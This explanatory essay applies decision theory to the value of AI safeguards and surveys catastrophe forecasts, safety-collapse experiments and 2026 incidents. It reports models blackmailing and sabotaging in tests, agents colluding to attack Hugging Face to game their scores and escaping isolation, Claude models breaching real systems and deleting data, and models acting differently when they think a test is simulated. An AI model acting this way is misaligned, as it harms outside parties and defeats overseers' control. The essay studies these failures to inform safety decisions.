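# Valuing AI safeguards when it is unknown whether the failures they prevent would occur

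## The decision and its four quantities

Companies that build large AI models can change a model's training or design to make serious harm less likely. The developer usually has a fair idea how much money, time or performance it must give up to make the change, but does not know whether the harm would otherwise occur. The change may be worth many times what the developer gives up if the harm would have occurred, but it brings no benefit if not. Valuing such a change is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Engineers and security analysts have long faced versions of this problem.

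### Safeguards

A safeguard is a change a developer makes to a model's training, architecture or surrounding system to prevent a harmful failure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts safeguards by whether they act on the data a model learns from, on the model itself, or on the system around it, such as by filtering the model's answers. This order follows an older one in product safety, which ranks inherently safe design above added guards, and guards above instructions to the user. Protection built into a product tends to keep working, while a guard can fail or be bypassed. For example, a factory that uses a flammable material can replace it with a non-flammable one, or keep it and install fire extinguishers (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Risk*, 2007).

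An architectural safeguard changes the structure of the model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents one called REX, built at Shanghai AI Laboratory for models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its outside filters, so REX targets the hazardous knowledge in the model itself. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which much of the network consists of separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. The researchers find the experts that hazardous text uses more than ordinary text does and add copies of them to the model. They then train the model further so that, among the experts, hazardous text can change only the new ones and ordinary text only the old ones. This concentrates hazardous knowledge in the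 new experts and reduces it in the old ones. Before public release, the developer deletes the new experts and lightly cleans up what remains.

In the model Qwen3.5, the deletion cut the score on a hazardous biology test by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a broad general knowledge test by less than 3 points. Most of the removal lasted through a round of ordinary further training, which raised the treated model's biology score from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best competing method, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

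A training safeguard changes what the model learns from, not its structure. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the AI company Anthropic developed after its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional test scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials, averaged over three such tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples explained its ethical reasons more often, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. A quite different set, in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice, matched that result with about 1/28 as much data.

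### Collapse and capability-only optimisation

The failure at issue is catastrophic safety collapse ("collapse" for short), a large, hard-to-reverse loss of safe behaviour in an AI system that causes severe harm. Researchers also use "safety collapse" in a narrower sense that doesn't include severe harm. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses it to mean a sharp rise in unsafe answers to harmful requests after further training on a harmless task, sometimes with as few as 100 examples. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports an extreme case in which ordinary further training reduced the refusal rate of Granite Guardian, a guard model that screens requests and answers for another system, from 85% to 0%. These are laboratory measurements of lost safe behaviour. Whether severe harm would follow depends on what the system can do and where people use it.

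Capability-only optimisation means training or modifying a system to perform better at tasks with no term, test or filter that protects safe behaviour. A training formula makes the missing piece visible. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, works by lowering an error score on those examples. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) describes a standard way to add protection. The trainer also measures how much worse the model has become on a set of safety examples since fine-tuning began, and either caps that figure or adds it as a penalty:

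task error + λ × safety degradation

Here λ is a weight that the trainer chooses. If λ is zero, there is no cap, and no safety test or filter is applied afterwards, the process is capability-only optimisation.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case just outside the strict definition of capability-only optimisation. Language models rewrote small programs, in many runs to make them more efficient, but the researchers also tested the programs for safety. In the leading example, the original program checks for permission before every protected action. The rewritten version stores the answer and reuses it until a version number changes, and it passes all the safety tests. The service then introduces a new kind of permission that can lapse while the version number stays the same. When it lapses, the rewritten program keeps acting without permission,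 while the original stops because it checks every time.

### Four possible outcomes

A developer either adopts a safeguard or does not, and collapse either would or would not occur without it. This gives four outcomes.

| | Without the safeguard, collapse would occur | Without the safeguard, collapse would not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts the safeguard | The developer pays the cost and prevents the loss. Observers see a quiet period. | The developer pays the cost and gains nothing. Observers see a quiet period. |
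| Developer does not adopt it | Collapse occurs, and the loss follows. | There is no cost and no loss. |

The table assumes a safeguard that always works. An imperfect one would sometimes leave the developer with both the cost and the loss.

Both outcomes in the upper row look the same from outside: a model with a safeguard, and nothing going wrong. An observer who sees only that cannot tell a needed safeguard from a needless one. (Taking the quiet as proof that the danger was never serious is the mistake known as the preparedness paradox.)

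Statisticians call acting against a danger that does not exist a false positive, and failing to act against a real one a false negative. The two errors can differ greatly in seriousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an aircraft engine with a suspected defect, where delaying a flight for a sound engine is a much smaller mistake than flying with a faulty one. The airline's mechanics can open the engine and find out whether the delay was necessary, but an AI developer who releases a model with its safeguard never sees the unprotected version in use.

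### The basic test

Four quantities describe the choice.

- *p*, the no-safeguard probability, is the probability that collapse would occur if the safeguard in question were absent and everything else went on as expected.
- *r*, the risk reduction, is the fraction of *p* that the safeguard removes. It is 1 for a perfect safeguard, 0 for a useless one, and negative for one that makes collapse more likely.
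- *L*, the loss, is the harm if collapse occurs.
- *C*, the cost, is everything given up to have the safeguard. For AI systems much of it goes by the name of the alignment tax.

The test is to adopt the safeguard if *p* × *r* × *L* exceeds *C*.

The rule comes from comparing expected values. The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. For a single bad event this is just the probability times the severity, a calculation that people have made since the 17th century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the probability of collapse falls to (1 − *r*)*p*, and the developer pays *C* whatever happens, so the expected total is (1 − *r*)*pL* + *C*. The safeguard is the cheaper choice when

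(1 − *r*)*pL* + *C* < *pL*

which rearranges to *prL* > *C*.

In Schneier on Security's *Security ROI* (2008), a shop has a 10% chance of being robbed in a given year, and a robbery would cost it $10,000. Its expected loss is $1,000 a year, so it should spend at most that much each year on a measure that cuts the chance of robbery to zero. A lock that halved the chance would have an *r* of 0.5 and be worth at most $500 a year.

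Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, applied the same formula to much larger decisions about American measures against hijacking, including air marshals at $1.2 billion a year and secondary cockpit barriers at $13.5 million a year. They define net benefit as the probability of a successful attack, times the losses, times the reduction in risk, minus the cost of the measure. Like *p*, their probability is the chance of failure "if the security measure were not in place". They note that governments and their regulatory agencies are normally risk-neutral, deciding by expected values alone, because a government can absorb losses that would ruin an individual.

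*r* covers only a safeguard's effect on the chance of the event, but some measures reduce the damage. Mueller and Stewart, writing in *Slate*, give the example of a dangerous bend in a road, where warning signs make an accident less likely and a crash barrier makes it less harmful. The signs act through *r*, while the barrier would count as a reduction in *L*. *p* must also cover the same period as *C*, for example the whole working life of a model.

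It is also easy to mismeasure *r*, which refers to collapse in actual use, not in test scenarios. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training cut misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 3%, a reduction of about 86%. That result can't be taken as an *r* of 0.86, because the training used scenarios built to resemble the test, and the researchers found that training of this sort did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

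### Known and unknown odds

The shopkeeper can get *p* from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a group of comparable cases. If one similar shop in ten is robbed each year, 10% is a sensible starting estimate. Engineers do the same with a component that has years of documented service. For a new type of component, they have to rely on experts' estimates, which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy need updating much more than estimates based on service records. Collapse is more like the new component. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the relevant historical data do not exist for loss of control over an AI system, which is one form collapse might take.

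The standard names for this difference come from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" only for situations where the odds are known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations where the odds are unknown, usually because the case is "in a high degree unique" and there is no group of similar cases to count. Decision theorists still use the two words in roughly this way. Everyday usage is looser, and in the phrase "risk reduction", risk just means the probability of collapse.

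The line between the two is less sharp in practice. Outside games of chance, hardly anyone knows a probability exactly, so treating a decision as one under risk is nearly always a simplification, and it is more useful for old components than for new ones. People may also have partial knowledge, such as knowing only that a probability lies between 0.1 and 0.4. Knight observed that a person facing a unique case tends to turn an opinion into odds anyway, and then treats those odds like any others.

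### An invented example, and the number in dispute

Suppose a company is about to train a new model and could add a safeguard that costs $0.2 billion (*C*). The safeguard would halve (*r* = 0.5) the probability (*p*) of a collapse that would do $1,000 billion of damage (*L*). These figures are invented, and a real developer's would be less precise. The value of *p* is unknown. Neither the company nor anyone else has released a comparable model without such a safeguard, so there is no base rate from which to estimate it.

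The example leaves *p* blank because it is the quantity people mostly dispute. Estimates of AI catastrophe in general suggest how widely they disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Estimates also vary within and between larger groups. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% for a similar question, which the audience of a public event at Harvard answered beforehand. Part of the gap arises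 because that audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and the question was worded somewhat differently.

More recent forecasts cover less extreme harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises a survey from May and June 2026 in which both AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050.

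The test multiplies by *p*, so two people who agree on everything else but put *p* at 5% and 50% will differ tenfold on what the same safeguard is worth. But none of these surveys provides the *p* the company needs, which is the probability for one model without one particular safeguard. The respondents were judging the future of AI as a whole, with whatever safeguards they expected developers to adopt.

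## Which failure probability matters, and whether it can be estimated

A forecast that already counts on a safeguard can be far lower than *p*, the probability that applies without it.

### With and without the safeguard

A reader explains the difference with an asteroid example in a comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid on course for Earth, and space agencies plan a deflection mission that has a 99% chance of working. A forecaster would correctly put the chance of an impact at 1%. This forecast is no reason to cancel the mission, because cancelling it would make the impact certain. Using 1% as *p* in the basic test would undervalue the mission by a factor of 100.

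The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes two ways a risk estimate can fall. Humanity's response to climate change lowered the risk by lowering emissions. Evidence that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions than scientists had feared also lowers the estimate, but only because the risk was always smaller than it looked. Only the first kind of fall can be credited to a safeguard. Ord's estimates of existential risk in *The Precipice* already allow for people responding to the dangers, and he wrote that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual.

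The baseline without intervention is clear for an asteroid mission and fairly clear for climate analysts, since companies have little reason to cut emissions without an incentive. It is harder to define for AI, as the same commenter points out, because companies make their systems controllable and reliable as a normal part of product development. Training a coding assistant to do what users want is both product work and safety work. No company would sell an AI system built without any safety work, because an assistant that ignored instructions and deleted files would lose customers.

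The commenter's conclusion that probabilities are useless here goes too far for a developer weighing one safeguard, because *p* is defined with only that safeguard removed and everything else kept. For REX, the method that deletes hazardous experts from a model, the developer would compare releasing the treated model with releasing an ordinary version, both with the usual training to follow instructions. "Everything else" is still somewhat vague, since a company that dropped a safeguard might test the model for longer or offer it to fewer users. The company has to decide which of these it would do before *p* has a definite meaning.

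Researchers rarely ask for forecasts both with and without protective measures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports both, from a study of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers. For each AI risk in their field, they estimated the probability of a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In one scenario, organisations and governments continued their existing practices without adding to them. In the other, they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. For AI misalignment, where a system pursues goals that conflict with what people want, the average probability was 8 percentage points lower in the second scenario, at 9%. That implies an *r* of a little under a half.

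This *r* is for a whole bundle of measures, though, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their brief description may have led experts to imagine different bundles. The first scenario also keeps every safeguard already in use, so it doesn't give the probability of failure if any one of them were absent.

Forecasts for the world also differ from forecasts for one model. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. The two statements are compatible because the first covers every system anyone might build in that time. A forecast for the whole world tends to overstate *p* for a single model, while one that counts on future safeguards tends to understate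 it. Nobody knows the size of either error, so a published figure can't serve even as an upper or lower limit on *p*.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection. They argue that nobody can justify any particular probability of human extinction from AI, so governments shouldn't base policy on one. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and if it relies on a forecast, the forecaster must be able to explain the number. Narayanan and Kapoor consider several ways to justify such a number and reject each.

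A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting past cases, as a car insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. These cases are called a reference class. Choosing one always takes judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Extinction from AI is unlike anything that has happened. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

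A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technological progress and how people govern it, and there is no comparable theory of either.

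That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and forecasters disagree widely. Narayanan and Kapoor take their figures from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to make out on the published graph. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

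Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that track records can't show which forecasters to believe about rare events. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a probability 10,000 times too high. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one event in a hundred. G's score suffers very little on those events, because the usual scoring rules give only a tiny penalty for a 1% forecast of something that doesn't happen.

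A calculation in the essay's notes gives the number of forecasts needed to tell F and G apart. G's minimum forecast is ε, here 0.01. F's average lead is of the order of ε² under the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is of the order of ε³ under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. Over *N* forecasts, chance moves the average score by about √(0.1/*N*). For F's lead to stand out, *N* has to be around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, under the logarithmic score and around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, under the Brier score.

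Underestimates are much easier to detect than overestimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of the range. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that belief also makes a disastrous change seem more likely. People who already worry about AI may also be more inclined to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that both kinds of self-selection raise the average estimates. They don't discuss possible reasons for underestimation because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions.

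Their criticism concerns public policy, and they accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions. A company adding a safeguard to its own model doesn't have to justify its estimate to every citizen. But if the estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the company's valuation of the safeguard will be wrong by the same factor.

### Forecasts since 2022

The disagreement persisted in a follow-up to the tournament, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in which 22 people worked through the question together. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The organisers had picked participants for their disagreement about the danger, so a wide gap is not surprising.

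In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. The range was similar in the 2022 tournament, where the median for a catastrophe of this size was about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. The 2026 questions varied the speed of progress but not the safeguards, so the answers still don't show what difference a safeguard makes.

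The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 tournament questions that have known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, compared with 24.6% for experts. This weakens, for AI, Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who trusts either group should prefer the superforecasters, although predicting how capable AI will become is a different task from predicting whether it will cause a catastrophe. The scores don't help with predicting catastrophe, because people's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

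The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton was asked about the 10% figure in September 2026. He said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and that it seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

### The case for estimating anyway

People who refuse to give numbers still make claims about risk, but in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Another reader of their essay objected that if the risk is so hard to estimate, they can't be confident that restrictions would increase it.

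Numerical estimates also make it possible to hold people to their views as events unfold. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and another gives it 80%. If the attack happens, the first person can multiply their estimate of catastrophe by up to 100 without contradicting their earlier forecasts, while the second can multiply theirs by at most 1.25. Comparing such forecasts with events can show over time whose picture of AI is more accurate, but a developer who must decide this year still needs a starting estimate.

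In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that the problem can be broken into parts. Extinction from AI would require someone to build a system more capable than humans, that system to be misaligned with human interests, and the misalignment to lead to extinction. Each part has precedents. AI already beats people at chess and Go, existing systems have pursued their goals in ways nobody wanted (one built to sort data quickly deleted it all because that was fastest), and invasive species have wiped out native ones. Tokson proposes estimating a probability for each part and multiplying them.

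The method is sound if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but multiplying the probabilities compounds the uncertainty. If each of the three could be from 10% to 50%, their product could be from 0.1% to 12.5%, again about a hundredfold range. The breakdown is more useful for showing which step a safeguard affects. A training safeguard mainly changes the second probability, so a developer can concentrate on that one.

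Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, goes further and calculates rates from many reference classes. Five of them offer a starting estimate for the chance of extinction within 50 years of the arrival of superhuman AI:

| Reference class | Range | Weighted average | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that die out when a more capable species appears | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | Biological extinctions may have different causes |
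| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | No invention has caused human extinction, so the starting assumption matters a great deal |
| Products with a serious defect, such as recalled cars and withdrawn drugs | Almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% | Such defects are probably quite unlike an AI pursuing the wrong goals |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% | The extrapolation to 8 billion deaths is tenuous |
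| Other suggested extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | Many of these are accidents, while an AI could act on goals |

The estimate in the row on inventions depends heavily on a judgement about which inventions to count as threatening, and the historical record does not settle that. Freitas-Groff begins with a standard assumption for an unknown rate, under which *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions give an estimate of 0.5/(*n* + 1). Counting 10 such inventions gives about 4.5%, and counting 100 gives about 0.5%.

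The estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the reference classes, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. Critics call this approach "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps choosing the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. High estimates depend largely on the comparison with humans' effect on other animals.

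### Whether such a wide range helps

A range this wide can still settle some decisions. The invented safeguard in the previous section cost $0.2 billion and halved the chance of a $1,000 billion loss. Its expected benefit equals its cost when

*p* = *C* / (*r* × *L*) = 0.2 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.0004

or 1 in 2,500. This is the break-even probability. Freitas-Groff's range is for human extinction, not the collapse of one model, but it can serve as an illustration. At 1 in 10,000 the safeguard would be worth $50 million, and at 1 in 6 about $83 billion. The price of $200 million lies between them, so the range doesn't decide the matter.

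The same safeguard would be worth adopting at every probability in the range if it cost $20 million, and at none if it cost $100 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a similar recommendation, to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. At prices in between, the developer only has to judge whether *p* is above or below the break-even probability, which is easier than estimating *p* exactly.

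The weak point is the lower bound on *p*. If *p* could be as low as 1 in 10 million, the safeguard would be certain to be worth buying only if it cost less than $50,000. A larger loss *L* raises that limit, and a large enough one would justify almost any safeguard, reasoning that Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager.

### Failures nobody has listed

All these estimates are for outcomes that someone has already thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI poses a deeper problem than the one Knight described, because people can't even list the events that need probabilities. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet, and proposes to keep moving events from the third group into the second.

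The proposal is modelled on American terrorism insurance. In one exercise, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a stated quantity of radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing in a stated direction. No such attack had ever happened. For AI, one team would write similarly detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each was and how much damage it would do. The organisers would add the results to the estimates for events that had already occurred, publish them and begin another round.

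Each scenario's contribution to the total expected yearly loss is its expected yearly frequency times its average loss. A catastrophe expected once in a thousand years that would cost $50 billion adds $50 million a year. An analyst who works from past events, with a 20% chance of also thinking of this one, will on average leave out $40 million of that.

Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters so that the underwriters can tell the writers when a frightening story is very unlikely. If the underwriters are too anxious, a single inflated estimate could push the total past the point where a regulator would ban a system. This is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance it.

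The most useful scenarios for valuing a safeguard are those with a step at which someone could have prevented the disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. In a second version, a monitoring system detects the terrorist's questions to the AI, and security agencies check laboratories for the ingredients. Ordinary forecasts leave out this comparison with and without a safeguard, but underwriters could estimate the expected loss in both versions. The difference would be the value of the monitoring in that scenario.

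So far the method is a proposal with a mathematical model. The model assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, but without a real catastrophe to compare against, nobody could tell if their estimates were all too high or all too low. The insurance precedent also covers less than the proposal needs, because the Atlanta exercise mainly asked insurers how large their losses would be, which corresponds to *L*, and did not ask how likely the attack was. To estimate *p* for an AI system, underwriters would need evidence of how models behave when a safeguard is missing, and for now most of that evidence comes from laboratory experiments.

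## What experiments and incidents show about systems optimised only for capability

Laboratory experiments can compare the same process with and without a protection, but they measure the loss of safe behaviour, not the harm that might follow. Several incidents in 2026 affected people outside the laboratory, though the damage was far from catastrophic.

### Laboratory experiments

In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, language models rewrote small programs over 12 rounds to make them cheaper to run. The programs did four kinds of task that require permission: reading session data, writing files, using approved tools and acting on a user's consent. Four tasks, three language models, two cost settings and 12 random seeds gave 288 matched cases. In one version, the programs faced half of the test categories for the first three rounds and all of them from the fourth, while in a comparison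 version they faced every test from the start.

When testing was only partial at first, 65 of the 288 final programs acted without permission, including 48 of the 72 that handled consent. None did when testing was full from the start. The later tests detected the unsafe programs, but the system kept running its current program whenever that program and both proposed replacements failed.

When Zhang and colleagues asked the models for clearer code instead of cheaper code, 43 programs were still unsafe, so the pressure to cut costs explains only part of the problem. Results also varied by model. In a follow-up with 66 histories per model, the running program was unsafe at some point in 45 of Qwen3 Coder's histories and 39 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, although Sonnet had repaired all of its programs by the end. GPT-5.6 Sol had no failures. These tests all used simulated environments, where an unsafe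 program could not hurt anyone.

The guard model Granite Guardian stopped refusing harmful requests after further training on just 2,000 general instructions with harmless answers. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports the same test on two other guard models, with 20 harmful requests for each.

| Guard model | Refusals before further training | Refusals after ordinary training | Refusals after training with a safety penalty |
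|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| WildGuard | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Only Granite Guardian collapsed completely. It produced text that neither refused nor complied with the harmful requests, which is useless in a guard. WildGuard got worse, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 9.2% to 17.1% on four larger sets of harmful requests. LlamaGuard-3 refused slightly more than before, though a change of two requests in 20 means little. The experiment did not test the guards in a live system, so it can't show whether any harm would have followed.

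A model can even lose the ability its trainers are trying to improve. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a Qwen model on programming problems and rewarded it only for correct code. Its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. That was a single run, but Lin saw the same rise and fall in repeated shorter runs with two sizes of model. A newer training method gave better results at the end of a series of runs, but within each run performance still fell about 17 percentage points from its peak.

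Lin measured coding accuracy, so this was a collapse of capability, not safety. A trainer who tracked only the coding score would notice it but would miss a similar fall in refusals.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

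OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) reports that the attack did not improve their scores.

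Whether the incident is evidence about *p* depends on which safeguards were active. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards". A technical report by OpenAI adds that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. For those guardrails, the incident was a failure without the safeguard, which is the situation *p* describes. OpenAI had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet, but they got around the isolation. Because that safeguard was in place and failed, the incident is also evidence about *r*, the risk reduction.

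In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. Its stopping may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the exercise.

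Here too, the company had deliberately switched off the cyberattack safeguards that come with its released models. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5. The cyber safeguards were off again, and this time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

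All of Anthropic's models had received some safety training, so none was optimised only for capability. The incidents show what can happen when a developer removes one layer of protection from such a model, but not how a model without any safety training would behave.

The incidents are difficult to turn into a failure rate. Anthropic found the first three in six of the 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about 1 run in 23,500. But when Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The rates are so different because the chance of failure is the chance that a model encounters such a situation multiplied by the chance that it then misbehaves. The first factor was small in Anthropic's test runs, but it depends on how people set up and use a model,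 so it could be much larger or smaller after release.

The companies reached different conclusions about whether training had caused the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of it. Anthropic looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop. It found such reasoning in training runs, but the reasoning did not become more common as training went on.

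None of these incidents was a collapse in the sense used here. Outsiders suffered real intrusions but no severe, large-scale harm, and Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Granite Guardian, by contrast, lost its safe behaviour completely but harmed nobody. Whether a complete loss of safe behaviour would lead to a catastrophe is still a matter of judgement.

### What clean tests can show

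A developer whose model passes thousands of safety tests may want to conclude that *p* is low. How far the tests support this is a matter of simple statistics. Suppose each trial has the same probability *q* of failure and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is 5% when the true failure rate *q* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher failure rate would make a clean series less than 5% likely, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 10,000 clean trials, this bound is 3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3,300. A model with that failure rate would fail about 300 times in a million uses.

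Because *p* covers a model's whole period of use, even a tiny failure rate per action can matter. The hypothetical safeguard in the earlier sections was worth its cost if *p* was above 1 in 2,500. Suppose a single bad action could cause the collapse and the model would take a million actions in its working life. To show that *p* was below 1 in 2,500, the company would have to show a failure rate per action below 1 in 2.5 billion, which would take about 7.5 billion trials without a failure.

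Trials that depend on each other provide less information than the same number of independent trials. In the follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had no failures across 792 program versions. If the versions were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.4%, but each version was a rewrite of an earlier one. Counting the 66 rewrite histories instead gives an upper bound of about 4.5%, and even these are not fully independent because some began from the same program.

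Agents that share information are a bigger problem. In Graber's account of the Hugging Face incident, about a dozen agents made the important discoveries, and several hundred others responded to them. The attacks by 700 agents are therefore closer to one failure than to 700 independent ones. For the same reason, many clean runs with properly isolated agents would have given little warning of what the agents would do together.

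Tests also cover only the conditions that testers think of. After Zhang and colleagues changed the rules, for example by adding permissions that could lapse unnoticed, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten acted without permission, even though they had passed every initial test. Anthropic also had no warning of its incidents from its pre-release tests. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

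Another weakness of simulated tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognises one. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, and might have held back on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had repeatedly said the same thing while attacking real systems. When Anthropic edited the record to make the signs of reality clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

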